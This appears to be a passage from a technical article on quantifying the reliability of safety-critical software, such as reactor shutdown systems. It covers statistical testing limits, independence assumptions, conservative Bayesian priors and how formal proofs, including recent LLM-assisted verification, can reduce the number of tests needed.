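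Korhonen and colleagues report that assessors used the second rule when they certified the protection system at Sizewell B. Littlewood and Wright say that in their own reactor project, which they do not name, the utility volunteered the statistical test and the regulator kept it separate from licensing.

None of these rules leads to a program being rejected; the required number of tests just keeps growing. Sequential tests, which Korhonen and colleagues also describe, can end in rejection. Suppose a good program has a pfd of 10⁻⁴ and a bad one 10⁻³, and the assessor accepts a 1% risk of passing the bad program and a 5% risk of rejecting the good one. After each test, the assessor divides the probability of the results so far for the bad program by their probability for the good one. A failure multiplies this ratio by ten, and a pass lowers it by about 0.09%. The assessor accepts the program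 once the ratio drops to about 0.01, which takes 5,058 tests if none fail, and rejects it if the ratio reaches 19.8, which happens if two failures occur within the first 1,800 tests.

### Where testing runs out

The same arithmetic limits what testing can show. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated the limit for a system allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. This is ten times stricter than the aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour. A system that just meets the 10⁻¹⁰ requirement runs for an average of 10¹⁰ hours before failing.

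Butler and Finelli asked how long a tester would wait, on average, to see one failure. If n copies run in parallel and each failed copy is replaced, the average wait is 10¹⁰ ÷ n hours. That is 1.14 million years with one copy, 114,000 years with ten and 114 years with 10,000. They remark that budgets rarely allow for more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

Even a test that ran for 114 years, until the first failure, would give weak evidence. If the tester allows a 5% risk of rejecting a good system, such a test will pass a system ten times worse than required more than half the time. Waiting for three failures cuts the risk of passing that bad system to about 1%, but takes an average of 342 years with 10,000 copies. A test without failures would have to run even longer to give 99% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. It would need 4.6 × 10¹⁰ hours, or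 about 525 years with 10,000 copies.

Service experience is limited in the same way. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft described earlier accumulates about 10⁸ flying hours in 30 years. If an onboard system never failed in that time, the record would support a failure rate below about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour with 95% confidence. That bound is thirty times higher than the aviation target, and the evidence would be complete only when the aircraft retired.

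Butler and Finelli also found an exception. Let K be the number of inputs the program handles per hour, T the length of the mission in hours, P the permitted failure probability for the mission and R the time needed to test one input. The mission has K × T inputs, so each may fail with a probability of about P ÷ (K × T). On average the tester waits for

R × K × T ÷ P

before the first failure. A program that acts less often can afford a higher failure probability per input, so it needs fewer tests. Their table takes P = 10⁻⁹, a ten-hour mission and a tenth of a second per test.

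| How often the program receives an input | Average time to the first failure in testing |
|---|---|
| 10 times a second | 1.14 million years |
| Once a second | 114,000 years |
| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
| Once an hour | 31.7 years |
| Once a day | 1.32 years |
| Once a month | 16 days |

Flight-control software belongs near the top of the table because it must read its inputs at least ten times a second. Butler and Finelli also think the lower rows are optimistic, because programs that run less often usually do more work each time, and the tester must also check each answer, which may take longer than producing it.

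Shutdown software still benefits from the exception. Each test demand on the reactor software lasts 65 seconds, so one simulator running in real time can complete 4,603 of them in about three and a half days and 46,050 in five weeks, not counting resets. At a plant with one demand a year, a pfd of 10⁻⁴ amounts to about 10⁻⁸ missed shutdowns per hour. Five weeks of testing can support that figure, while checking it by watching a single plant would take tens of thousands of years.

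Testing can also support a modest target for software that runs continuously. For 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, ten copies must each run without failure for about 3,000 hours, or four months. A target of 10⁻⁵ takes 100 copies for the same four months. By this calculation, testing alone can't demonstrate 10⁻⁹ failures per hour before service for software that acts many times a second. Such software may still be reliable, and the calculation doesn't address what an assessor could conclude from other kinds of evidence.

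Butler and Finelli saw two options and liked neither. One was to relax the requirement to a level that tests can reach, and the other was to stop trying to establish the number by experiment. Littlewood and Strigini suggest a third, designing the installation so that no single program needs such a number. They cite draft British guidance from 1991 that barred safety analysts of nuclear plants from assuming a pfd below 10⁻⁴ for critical software. Finland, according to Korhonen and colleagues, required the whole emergency shutdown function to fail on fewer than one demand in 100,000. A plant that had to satisfy both rules would need a second means of shutting down.

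## Checking that the tests can be treated as independent

The bounds in the last section come from raising 1 − p to the power of the number of tests. That is correct only if every test has the same chance of failing and no test's result affects the next. Statisticians call such a series a Bernoulli process. Its counterpart for continuous operation, with a constant failure rate, is a Poisson process. Drawing demands at random from the operational profile helps keep the chances equal, but it can't stop one test from leaving something in the program's memory that affects the next.

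Some engineers doubt that software can meet these assumptions. Tudor (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a message to a system safety mailing list, wrote that a program either works in its context of use or doesn't. In their 2022 paper, Daniels and Tudor call the Bernoulli model of software failures "fundamentally flawed", though they accept that it may suit a simple interlock with no memory. Two replies appeared in the same journal that year. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, examined their examples one by one. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, objected that Daniels and Tudor had mixed up misuse of the method, poor fit of the model and shortage of evidence.

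### A counter, a leap day and a million copies

In one of Daniels and Tudor's examples, a program adds one to a 16-bit counter each time it runs. The counter cannot go above 65,535, so on run 65,536 it wraps round to zero and the program gives a wrong output. A tester who had watched 65,535 clean runs would claim a pfd below 7 × 10⁻⁵ with 99% confidence, even though the next run is certain to fail.

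Ladkin replies that these runs were never Bernoulli trials, because the outcome of each depends on how many came before it. A trial needs a defined starting state, and Daniels and Tudor do not give one. If the program resets its memory before every demand, in service as well as in testing, the counter never gets near its limit and the fault is harmless.

If the counter keeps running in service, the tester can instead start each test from a counter value drawn at random from those that occur in use, much as Strigini and Littlewood proposed with their saved memory states. Each test then has one chance in 65,536 of failing, a pfd of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, and the usual calculation works. The example shows that consecutive runs can't always be counted as independent tests, but the method is still valid where the tester can reset or sample the starting state.

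Another of their programs cannot handle 29 February. It starts on 1 March 2016, runs for 35,040 hours without a failure until the end of 28 February 2020, and fails the next day. Applied to those 35,040 hours, the formula for continuous operation would put its failure rate below 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour with 99% confidence.

In this example, the date is an input, and the record does not include 29 February. Littlewood and Strigini call this a textbook mistake, and note that Daniels and Tudor cite no case of anyone making it. A tester who controls the program's clock can avoid it. If each test gets a random date from the four-year cycle of 1,461 days, 4,603 tests have a 96% chance of including 29 February at least once. Ladkin describes another common approach, which is to separate out the date-dependent code and check it by analysis, though the separation does not always succeed.

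So the leap day defeats only a claim based on an incomplete sample of dates. But Daniels and Tudor also make an objection that is harder to answer, that it is very hard to identify everything in the environment that a program depends on. Ladkin accepts that this is a practical problem. He describes a North Sea experiment in which jamming GPS signals stopped a ship's radar. The manufacturer had said the radar did not use GPS, but one small component relied on it for timing. Ladkin answers that developers of safety-critical systems must know exactly what inputs their software takes. An assessor still has to establish that they do, and tests without failures don't reveal an influence that stayed constant throughout.

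Daniels and Tudor also compare one copy of a program running for a million hours with a million copies running for an hour each. The formula treats both cases alike, yet the one-hour runs give no reason to expect that the program will last two hours. Ladkin answers that a million trials on one copy and one trial on each of a million copies are nearly the same experiment. That is right for shutdown software that starts afresh on every demand, but not necessarily for software that runs continuously, whose failure rate may climb over days as its memory fills up.

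This example shows that short runs cannot be pooled to support a claim about long ones. Running each copy for as long as the software will run between restarts avoids the problem. If an aircraft's computers restart before every ten-hour flight, 100,000 copies running for ten hours each give the same million hours of testing, and each run covers a whole flight.

Daniels and Tudor would rather rely on rigorous development. They point out that in nearly 30 years no airliner in passenger service has been lost because software developed to DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, failed to implement its requirements correctly. Littlewood and Strigini reply that this is a statistical argument made without the numbers. To complete it, somebody would have to show that most of these systems had achieved 10⁻⁹ and that following the standard was the reason.

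### Conditions for using the formulas

Littlewood and Strigini consider the Bernoulli model reasonable for reactor protection, where demands may come a year apart and the failure probability should stay roughly constant for some time. For software in general, Ladkin and Littlewood set out conditions an assessor must show are met before using the formulas. The table lists these conditions with checks that would suit the reactor software.

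| Condition | A possible check |
|---|---|
| Every run starts from a defined state | Confirm the reset before each demand, and leave out runs that began without it |
| The output depends only on the current input | Run the same demands in two different orders and compare the outputs |
| The failure probability stays constant | Keep the version, hardware and profile fixed throughout |
| Nobody misses a failure | Re-examine tests in which other equipment failed |
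| Future inputs have the same distribution as the recorded ones | Compare real demands with the test profile after installation |
| No hidden influence affects the results | Vary the clock, radio signals and processor load |

The requirement about current inputs still allows a program to remember some earlier readings. For example, a program that trips the reactor when the temperature rises too fast has to remember recent readings. Ladkin and Littlewood call such a program "effectively stateless" if the assessor can treat the whole sequence of readings as one input and nothing is left in memory when the next demand begins. Software that restarts on a schedule can also qualify, with everything between two restarts counted as one input. An operating system may not qualify even if it restarts. Ladkin and Littlewood report that the Linux kernel is designed to leave part of its memory uncleared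 at start-up, as a source of random numbers, so a reboot does not return it to a defined state.

They also insist that the distribution of future inputs be identical to the recorded one, not just similar. Some critical software enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs, and suppliers usually leave maintenance sessions out of their operating records. If that combination occurs occasionally at a new site, the software will fail more often there than it did in the records. No assessor can prove that two distributions are identical, so the claim also needs an estimate of how much a mismatch could matter, like the earlier estimate for sensors out of service.

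The assessor also has to decide which runs count as tests. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* treats a run that hangs, or stops on an error such as division by zero, as a failed test, and excludes runs that began in an unacceptable state. It also warns that a hardware breakdown can mask a software failure in the same run, so discarding the run may discard evidence of the software failure.

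If several tests fail, the tester can check whether the failures bunch together. When there are no failures to compare, the case for independence has to rest on the design and on checks like those in the table.

### Where the numbers are practical

In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues that quantification won't suit every program, but that where it is practical, an estimate that is right to within a factor of ten can change what engineers do.

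In his example, a system fails if mechanical part C fails, or if the software and its mechanical backup B both fail. C fails with probability 10⁻⁵ and B with probability 10⁻². Analysts who give the software an implausibly low failure probability, such as 10⁻³¹, will conclude that only C is worth improving. But if the evidence supports a figure no lower than 10⁻² for the software, and the software and B fail independently, then both fail with probability 10⁻⁴, which is ten times the probability that C fails.

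Ashmore's automated tests ran at 320 a second on each processor core. At that speed, a 32-core machine would take under eight minutes to run the 4.61 million tests needed for a bound of 10⁻⁶ at 99% confidence. If a program takes three 8-bit numbers and three on-off flags, the machine could try all 134 million input combinations in under four hours. Testing every combination doesn't require independent tests or an operational profile, provided that the program has no memory and the oracle is right.

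### Results that come in groups

Sometimes the tester knows why the test results depend on each other. Suppose the tester runs 2,000 demands in 100 sessions of 20, starting each session from a saved state of the plant. If the program fails once in a session, that state may make it fail again.

Let ρ be the correlation between any two results from the same session. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. With m tests in a session, the variance of the number of failures is

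m p(1 − p) + m(m − 1) ρ p(1 − p),

where the first term comes from the individual tests and the second from the pairs. This is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times the variance for independent tests. Dividing the number of tests by that factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent tests that would carry the same information. For a correlation of 0.2 it is

2,000 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.2) = 2,000 ÷ 4.8 ≈ 417.

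If all 2,000 tests pass, the 95% confidence bound on the pfd is therefore about 7.2 × 10⁻³, compared with 1.5 × 10⁻³ for independent tests. This bound is cautious because, when failures are rare, a correlation of 0.2 allows an average of at most 4.8 failures in each session that has any, and smaller bunches would be easier to detect.

Even a correlation of 0.01 cuts the effective number of tests to 1,681. Longer sessions help little, because at a correlation of 0.2 no session counts as more than five independent tests, however many it contains. The tester gains far more by starting new sessions from different states.

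### How clean tests can lower confidence

An assessor may think the tests are probably independent without being sure. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) builds that doubt into the calculation, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the work. They use conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which takes the least favourable prior that fits the few beliefs an assessor can justify.

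Their model of the tests, which Klotz published in 1973, has two unknowns. One is the pfd, x, and the other is λ, the probability that a failure follows a failure. If λ equals x, the tests are independent. If λ is larger, failures cluster, and so do successes. After a success, the next test fails with probability (1 − λ)x ÷ (1 − x), so the probability of n tests without a failure is

(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x ÷ (1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹.

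A program with a pfd of 10⁻³ has about a 1% chance of passing 4,603 independent tests. If λ is 0.5, the chance rises to about 10%. If λ is 1, every result repeats the first, so the chance is 99.9% however many tests are run. Salako and Zhao point to practical faults that could produce such misleading successes, such as a test generator that produces only easy demands or an oracle that overlooks failures.

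Suppose an assessor is 75% sure that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁵, wants to claim that it is below 10⁻⁴, and puts a 1% probability on clustering. The least favourable prior then contains three possibilities:

- a good program with a pfd of exactly 10⁻⁵ and independent tests (75%)
- a bad program with a pfd just above 10⁻⁴ and independent tests (24%)
- an equally bad program with λ equal to 1 (1%).

Write θ for the 75%, φ for the 1%, ε for 10⁻⁵ and b for 10⁻⁴. After n clean tests, the confidence that the pfd is below b is

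θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − b)ⁿ + φ(1 − b)].

The last column of the table gives the result if the assessor is 75% confident that the program has no faults (ε = 0).

| Clean tests | No doubt about independence | 1% doubt | 1% doubt, program may be fault-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88.1% | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| 50,000 | 99.6% | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 96.5% | 98.7% |
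| 500,000 | over 99.9% | 33.6% | 98.7% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 0.3% | 98.7% |

With 1% doubt, confidence peaks at about 54,000 tests and then falls, even though the program has not become any worse. A program with a pfd of 10⁻⁵ should fail about ten times in a million tests and has about a one in 22,000 chance of passing them all. The bad program with λ equal to 1 passes almost every time, so further passes make it more likely that the program being tested is the bad one.

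Confidence in the last column never falls, because a fault-free program would also pass every time. But it levels off at 98.7%, and more testing can't raise it to 99%. The assessor first has to reduce the doubt below about 0.76% with other evidence, for instance by checking the oracle.

The fall also occurs with priors other than the three-point one. In the earlier paper, Salako and Zhao tried three smooth Beta priors with an average pfd of 10⁻⁴, allowing a 5% chance that failures cluster and a 5% chance that they tend to alternate with successes. Confidence rose and then fell towards zero with all three. Of the two possibilities, only clustering noticeably affected confidence after a clean run.

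Small doubts about independence can have large effects. In the later paper, Salako and Zhao consider 100,000 clean tests of a program that cannot be fault-free. If the tests are independent, the bound at 99% confidence is 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. A 0.35% doubt about clustering raises it to 0.1. These are worst cases, and an assessor who can justify more detailed beliefs may do better. The model also assumes that each result depends directly only on the one before, so it does not describe a counter that wraps after 65,536 runs.

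### When a failure helps

A single failure among many successes rules out a λ of 1, because the results do not all repeat the first. With the same three possibilities as before, one failure in 10,000 tests gives 43% confidence, down from 87% for a run with no failures. One failure in 100,000 tests gives over 99.9%, up from 96.5% for a run with no failures. In 100,000 tests, we would expect the good program to fail about once and the bad one about ten times.

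This simple calculation exaggerates the benefit because it keeps the three possibilities fixed. The full method replaces the λ of 1 with the next least favourable value. Salako and Zhao find that every additional failure greatly increases the number of tests required. If the failures are isolated and the assessor's doubt about clustering is at least as large as the initial confidence in the program, further testing gives no confidence.

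After a clean run, a tester can get similar reassurance by planting known faults in a copy of the program and checking whether the test demands trigger them and the oracle flags the failures.

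## Combining tests with evidence from development and proof

An assessor usually knows something about the program before a test. There are records of how the developers worked and what reviewers found, similar products may already be in service, and someone may have proved that the code has certain properties. It is difficult to turn this evidence into a probability that can be combined with the test results.

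The assessors at Sizewell B combined the evidence informally, according to *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011). The protection software originally had to reach a pfd of 10⁻⁴, but nuclear experts could not agree that the development process, the testing and the static analysis (examining code without running it) supported that figure. A review of the whole plant then showed that 10⁻³ would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could also shut the reactor down. The regulators accepted 10⁻³ on qualitative evidence and licensed the reactor before extensive statistical testing supported the figure. Bishop and colleagues point out that it was unclear how confident the assessors were in either figure, or how confident they needed to be.

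### What a good development record is worth

Evidence about the development process is indirect. If a review finds 40 faults, the reviewers may have been thorough or the programmers may have been careless. In *A Direct Path To Dependable Software*, Jackson objects that an argument from good practice is only as strong as the practice is effective, and wants developers to produce direct evidence that the software does what they claim.

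A developer might answer that the method has always worked before. Suppose n earlier products built by the same method all met their reliability target. Littlewood and Strigini treat each product as an independent trial with the same unknown probability of success, s, and start with a flat prior. After n successes the density of s is (n + 1)sⁿ, so the chance that the next product also meets its target is

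∫ s × (n + 1)sⁿ ds = (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2),

with the integral running from 0 to 1. Five successes give 86% and ten give 92%. It takes 98 to reach 99%, and few organisations have built 98 similar safety systems.

Even this number is probably too high, because the new product may differ from the old ones in some way that matters, and developers seldom have data showing that their earlier products met such targets. A strong prior belief in the method would raise the number, but, as with short tests, most of the resulting figure would come from that belief.

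Service records of similar products have the same limit. Littlewood and Wright (1995), in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*, call products similar if an assessor, before seeing them run, would have no reason to expect one to be more reliable than another. In their example, three earlier products have each handled ten million demands without a failure. Under the broader priors they tried, a fourth product then has about a 75% chance of doing the same. If the fourth product itself had handled ten million demands without a failure, its chance of handling another ten million would be above 90%.

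They conjecture that with N earlier products the chance tends to N ÷ (N + 1), however long the clean records are. If so, an assessor would need 99 earlier products to reach 99%. The old records are still worth having, since they cost the developer almost nothing. In one case, adding the other three records to the product's own cut the chance of a failure in the next ten million demands from 4% to 1%.

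### How a convenient prior adds optimism

Suppose that, after weighing such evidence, the assessor is 90% sure that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁴. Eight earlier products that had all achieved 10⁻⁴ would justify this confidence by the (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2) rule. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) say they have also met people who infer the same confidence from strict development to SIL 4, but they do not endorse the inference.

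Ordinary Bayesian updating needs a complete prior, and 90% confidence that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴ does not supply one. An easy way to get one is to pick a Beta distribution that fits, such as one with a = 1 and b = 23,025. But that distribution leaves only about one chance in ten billion that the pfd is above 10⁻³, so the assessor would have far more than 99% confidence that it is below 10⁻³ before running any tests.

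The assessor had 10% doubt remaining, and the shape of the curve put nearly all of it between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, where it does not weaken the claim. Nobody had any evidence that the doubt belonged in that range.

### Finding the least favourable prior

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) avoids this by using the least favourable prior that fits the assessor's stated belief. Here the assessor is 90% sure that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁴, and the claim is that it is at most 10⁻³.

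The 90% probability can lie anywhere between pfds of 0 and 10⁻⁴. Clean tests count most in favour of the lowest pfds, so the worst case for the claim puts all 90% at 10⁻⁴. The remaining 10% weakens the claim most if it lies above 10⁻³, where the claim is false. A few dozen clean tests would nearly eliminate it at a pfd of 0.1, but clean tests reduce it most slowly just above 10⁻³, so the worst case puts it there.

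The least favourable prior therefore has only two points. After n clean tests, the confidence that the pfd is at most 10⁻³ is

0.9(1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ ÷ [0.9(1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − 10⁻³)ⁿ].

This starts at 90% and reaches 95.7% after 1,000 tests. For 99%, the first term has to be 99 times the second, which means

(0.9999 ÷ 0.999)ⁿ ≥ 11, or n ≥ 2,663.

Without the prior belief the assessor needed about 4,600 tests. The next table repeats the calculation for other strengths of belief.

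| Initial confidence that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁴ | Clean tests for 99% confidence in 10⁻³ |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5,103 |
| 75% | 3,883 |
| 90% | 2,663 |
| 95% | 1,834 |
| 99% | 0 |

In the first row, an assessor who is 50% sure of 10⁻⁴ or better needs more tests than one with a flat prior, even though the flat prior gives that only one chance in 10,000. This is because the flat prior puts most of its probability on high failure rates, which a few tests without failure make very unlikely. CBI puts all the remaining probability on the failure rates that take the most tests to rule out. With CBI, the assessor needs fewer tests than with the flat prior only if they are more than about 61% sure of 10⁻⁴ or better.

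For the reactor software, the 90% belief saves little time. The 1,940 tests it replaces would take about 35 hours on one simulator, probably less time than it would take to argue for the belief. The belief also does not help with stricter targets, where testing takes longer. If the claim is 10⁻⁴, the worst prior has 90% of its probability exactly at 10⁻⁴ and 10% just above it. No feasible amount of testing can distinguish the two, so the confidence stays at 90%.

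### A bound on the expected pfd

Analysts who calculate the risk of a whole plant usually want one number for the software. The natural choice is the expected pfd, the average over everything the assessor thinks possible, which is also the chance that the next demand fails. Bishop and colleagues derived its worst case. Let x be the assessor's doubt that the pfd is at most y. Before any tests, the worst prior puts 1 − x at y and puts x on a program that fails every time, so

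expected pfd ≤ (1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy.

The worst-case probability of failure can never be smaller than the assessor's doubt about the claimed bound. If the assessor is 90% confident that the probability of failure is at most 10⁻⁴, the worst case is 0.10009, which assumes that the software always fails if the bound is wrong. To bring the worst case down to 10⁻³, the assessor would have to be 99.91% confident in the 10⁻⁴ bound.

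Bishop and colleagues wrote the paper to examine reasoning they had met in real safety cases, where someone who is 99% sure that the pfd is below 10⁻⁵ takes it as certain, to be safe, that the pfd is below 10⁻³. The 99% belief alone gives a bound of about 10⁻², ten times worse than 10⁻³.

Clean tests improve the bound quickly. A single success rules out a program that always fails, so the doubt moves to a lower pfd, z. The bound becomes

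[(1 − x)(1 − y)ⁿ y + x(1 − z)ⁿ z] ÷ [(1 − x)(1 − y)ⁿ + x(1 − z)ⁿ],

where z takes the value that makes the result largest. If z is too high, the program would probably have failed during the tests, and if it is too low, it adds little to the average. After 2,663 clean tests in the running example, the worst z is about 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ and the expected pfd is at most 1.15 × 10⁻⁴. The worst prior for this question differs from the worst prior for the confidence claim, which had its doubt just above 10⁻³.

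The bound then levels off. In one of the paper's examples, an assessor is 99% sure that the pfd is at most 5 × 10⁻⁴. The bound falls from 0.0105 before testing to 5.73 × 10⁻⁴ after 50 clean tests and 5.04 × 10⁻⁴ after 1,000, but no number of tests takes it below 5 × 10⁻⁴. This is because the calculation places the whole 99% probability at exactly that value, although the assessor surely thinks some of it belongs at lower values.

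### The probability of perfection

One remedy is to ask experts for a second belief, such as the chance that the pfd is below 10⁻⁶. Bishop and colleagues doubt that experts can answer, because people judge the extreme ends of a distribution poorly. They prefer to ask for the probability of perfection, which is the probability that the software has no fault that could cause a failure in its intended use.

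An assessor can at least argue for such a value. The program does one simple thing, its design is simple, and parts of it have been formally verified, so the developers may have got it completely right. Someone who believes that a program is too complex to be free of faults, yet almost never fails, needs quite different evidence. Bishop and colleagues think that experts would be more comfortable with the first kind of judgement. That does not make the judgement accurate, and checking it against past programs again raises the problem of short track records.

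Prior belief that the program is perfect reduces the number of tests needed for any target bound p₀. If the assessor is 90% sure that the program is perfect, the worst prior puts the other 10% just above p₀, and 99% confidence in the bound requires (1 − p₀)ⁿ ≤ 1/11. That takes about 52% of the tests needed without any prior belief.

| Bound on the pfd, 99% confidence | No prior belief | 90% sure of 10⁻⁴ | 90% sure of perfection |
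|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 4,603 | 2,663 | 2,397 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 46,050 | out of reach | 23,978 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 460,515 | out of reach | 239,789 |

Belief in perfection also removes the floor under the expected pfd. The assessor in the example is 99% sure that the pfd is at most 5 × 10⁻⁴. If 50 of those 99 percentage points are on perfection, the bound on the expected pfd after 1,000 clean tests is 1.89 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 5.04 × 10⁻⁴. With 90 points on perfection, it is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

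Clean tests cannot establish perfection without further assumptions. In Bishop and colleagues' calculation, the probability of perfection approaches 1 as tests accumulate, but they use the prior that is worst for the expected pfd, which gives every imperfect program a pfd of y or above. The prior that is worst for perfection gives imperfect programs pfds so close to zero that they would pass any test. Suppose an assessor assigns 50% to perfection, 40% to an imperfect program with a pfd of at most 10⁻⁴, and 10% to anything worse. Even an endless clean run then guarantees a probability of perfection of only 50 ÷ 90, or about 56%.

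### Predicting the next demands

The bound on the expected pfd is a poor guide to whether the software will get through all the demands of its lifetime. With 90% confidence that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁴ and no tests, the bound is 0.10009. Raising (1 − 0.10009) to the 46th power suggests a 0.8% chance of surviving 46 demands, but the true worst-case chance is about 90%. The 10% doubt is about whether this one program is bad, so the operator takes that risk once rather than on each demand.

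Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, found the exact worst case for any number of future demands, any test record and any set of beliefs about ranges of the pfd. They then returned to the stopping rule that requires a 99% chance of no failure in the next 46 demands. For this, they kept only two of the beliefs that a flat prior implies: a one-in-a-million chance that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁶ and a one-in-10,000 chance that it is at most 10⁻⁴.

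| Failures so far | Total tests, flat prior | Total tests, worst prior that fits the two statements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

With no failures, the worst prior puts almost all its probability on a pfd of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. A program with that pfd has just over a 1% chance of failing in the next 46 demands, and it takes tens of thousands of tests to make that pfd improbable. So the flat prior, which seems to express ignorance, was supplying about nine-tenths of the evidence.

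The two statements are also very pessimistic, since they make it almost certain that the pfd is above 10⁻⁴. An assessor who can justify being 90% sure that it is not above 10⁻⁴ needs only 316 clean tests for the same prediction, instead of 46,861. The difference comes entirely from what the assessor believed before testing, so an unjustified 90% would seriously undermine the prediction.

If the 90%-sure assessor sees one failure, the worst-case chance of surviving the next 46 demands drops to zero, and no number of later successes restores it. In the worst case, all of the 90% was belief that the program is perfect, which the failure disproves, and the other 10% was belief that it fails almost every time. Salako and Muhammad defend this result, though it seems absurd for a program that has just passed thousands of tests, because the assessor's stated beliefs do not rule the bad case out.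 To avoid it, the assessor needs to state more than this single belief, in particular how likely it is that the pfd is low but not zero.

Even then, a failure permanently limits the reliability that can be claimed. In another of their examples, the assessor is 90% sure that the software is perfect and assigns nearly all the remaining probability to pfds below 10⁻⁵. The worst-case chance of surviving the next 10,000 demands rises towards 1 as failure-free tests accumulate, but after one failure it can never exceed 90.5%.

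### What a proof covers

The strongest argument that a program is perfect would be a proof, but Littlewood and Strigini saw two problems with this in 1993. The proof may contain a mistake, in which case the true failure rate could be anything. A proof also concerns a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. They thought proofs might eventually give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems existed yet.

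Software that checks each step of a proof has since reduced the first problem, and writing proofs now takes much less effort. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, the kind of work that used to take experts years. The proofs apply to the compiled code that a processor runs, so they do not depend on the compiler translating the source correctly.

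The property is narrow, however. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points, small programs that feed arbitrary data to a library to provoke crashes. In a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, each program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. An image library that always returned a blank picture could satisfy that property.

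In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that a checked proof verifies only its own model and specification, so as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove. They were writing for Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification services. They discuss an Anthropic engineer who had an AI model formalise a software toolkit and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it does not yet show that the code is correct.

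For the reactor software, a no-crash proof would remove one kind of failure from the pfd. It would not rule out a trip that comes two seconds late or a wrongly entered limit. Since the assessor does not know what share of the pfd came from crashes, the proof alone does not reduce the number of tests required below 4,603.

A proof that a trip signal follows every crossing of a limit within half a second would cover the whole requirement, and could support a probability of perfection. Suppose the assessor gives a 1% chance to a mistake in the proof or its checker, 3% to a mismatch between the model and the real equipment, and 6% to a requirement that leaves out something the plant needs. The total doubt is at most 10%, whether or not the three are related, so the probability of perfection is at least 90% and 2,397 clean tests are enough for 10⁻³. The 6% is the least trustworthy of these figures,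 because engineers who misunderstood the plant may have built the same mistake into the simulator.

### Proving some inputs and sampling the rest

Sometimes a proof succeeds for most inputs and fails for a few. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) combines such partial proofs with testing. The paper's tool, DiSE, divides the inputs into regions according to the branches the program takes. It uses an automatic solver to try to prove that the program behaves correctly throughout each region. Where the solver reaches no answer, DiSE runs the program on random inputs from that region alone.

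In an illustration of DiSE, a monitor reads a number that is usually small. The solver can prove that the monitor always gives the right answer for numbers below 50. Numbers of 50 or more make up only 0.57% of use, but there the monitor's behaviour depends on a condition too hard for the solver. Ordinary sampling would draw a number from that region about once in 176 runs, while DiSE draws every further test from it.

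Proving a program correct on part of its input space reduces the testing needed to support a reliability claim. Let w be the share of real use that falls in the unproved region, and r the failure probability within it. If the program never fails elsewhere, its overall failure probability is w × r. To claim a bound of 10⁻⁹ with 95% confidence, ordinary testing needs 3 × 10⁹ runs without a failure. If w is 10⁻³, testing only needs to show that r is at most 10⁻⁶, which takes 3 × 10⁶ failure-free runs in the unproved region. If w is 10⁻⁶, 3,000 such runs are enough.

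In theory, this avoids the limit that Butler and Finelli found for testing alone. It depends on proving correct behaviour for at least 99.9% of use, and the tool is still some way from doing that for a reactor. Ray and Thakkar began with 601 programs from a public verification contest and could evaluate 126. They dropped 158 for using features such as pointers and decimal (floating-point) numbers, which are common in control software. They dropped most of the rest because the programs ran too long, took no inputs or raised errors.

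With up to 2,000 runs on each of the 126 programs, DiSE found the exact failure probability of 59, which sampling alone can never do. But its median margin of error was 0.003, compared with 0.0005 for plain sampling, and each method had the smaller margin on about half the programs. DiSE does best when failures are rare and confined to a small region. In one such case, it took about 520 runs to determine whether a program met its target, while plain sampling had not done so after 200,000 runs when the target was close to the true value. For events more common than about one in a hundred, plain sampling took less computation.

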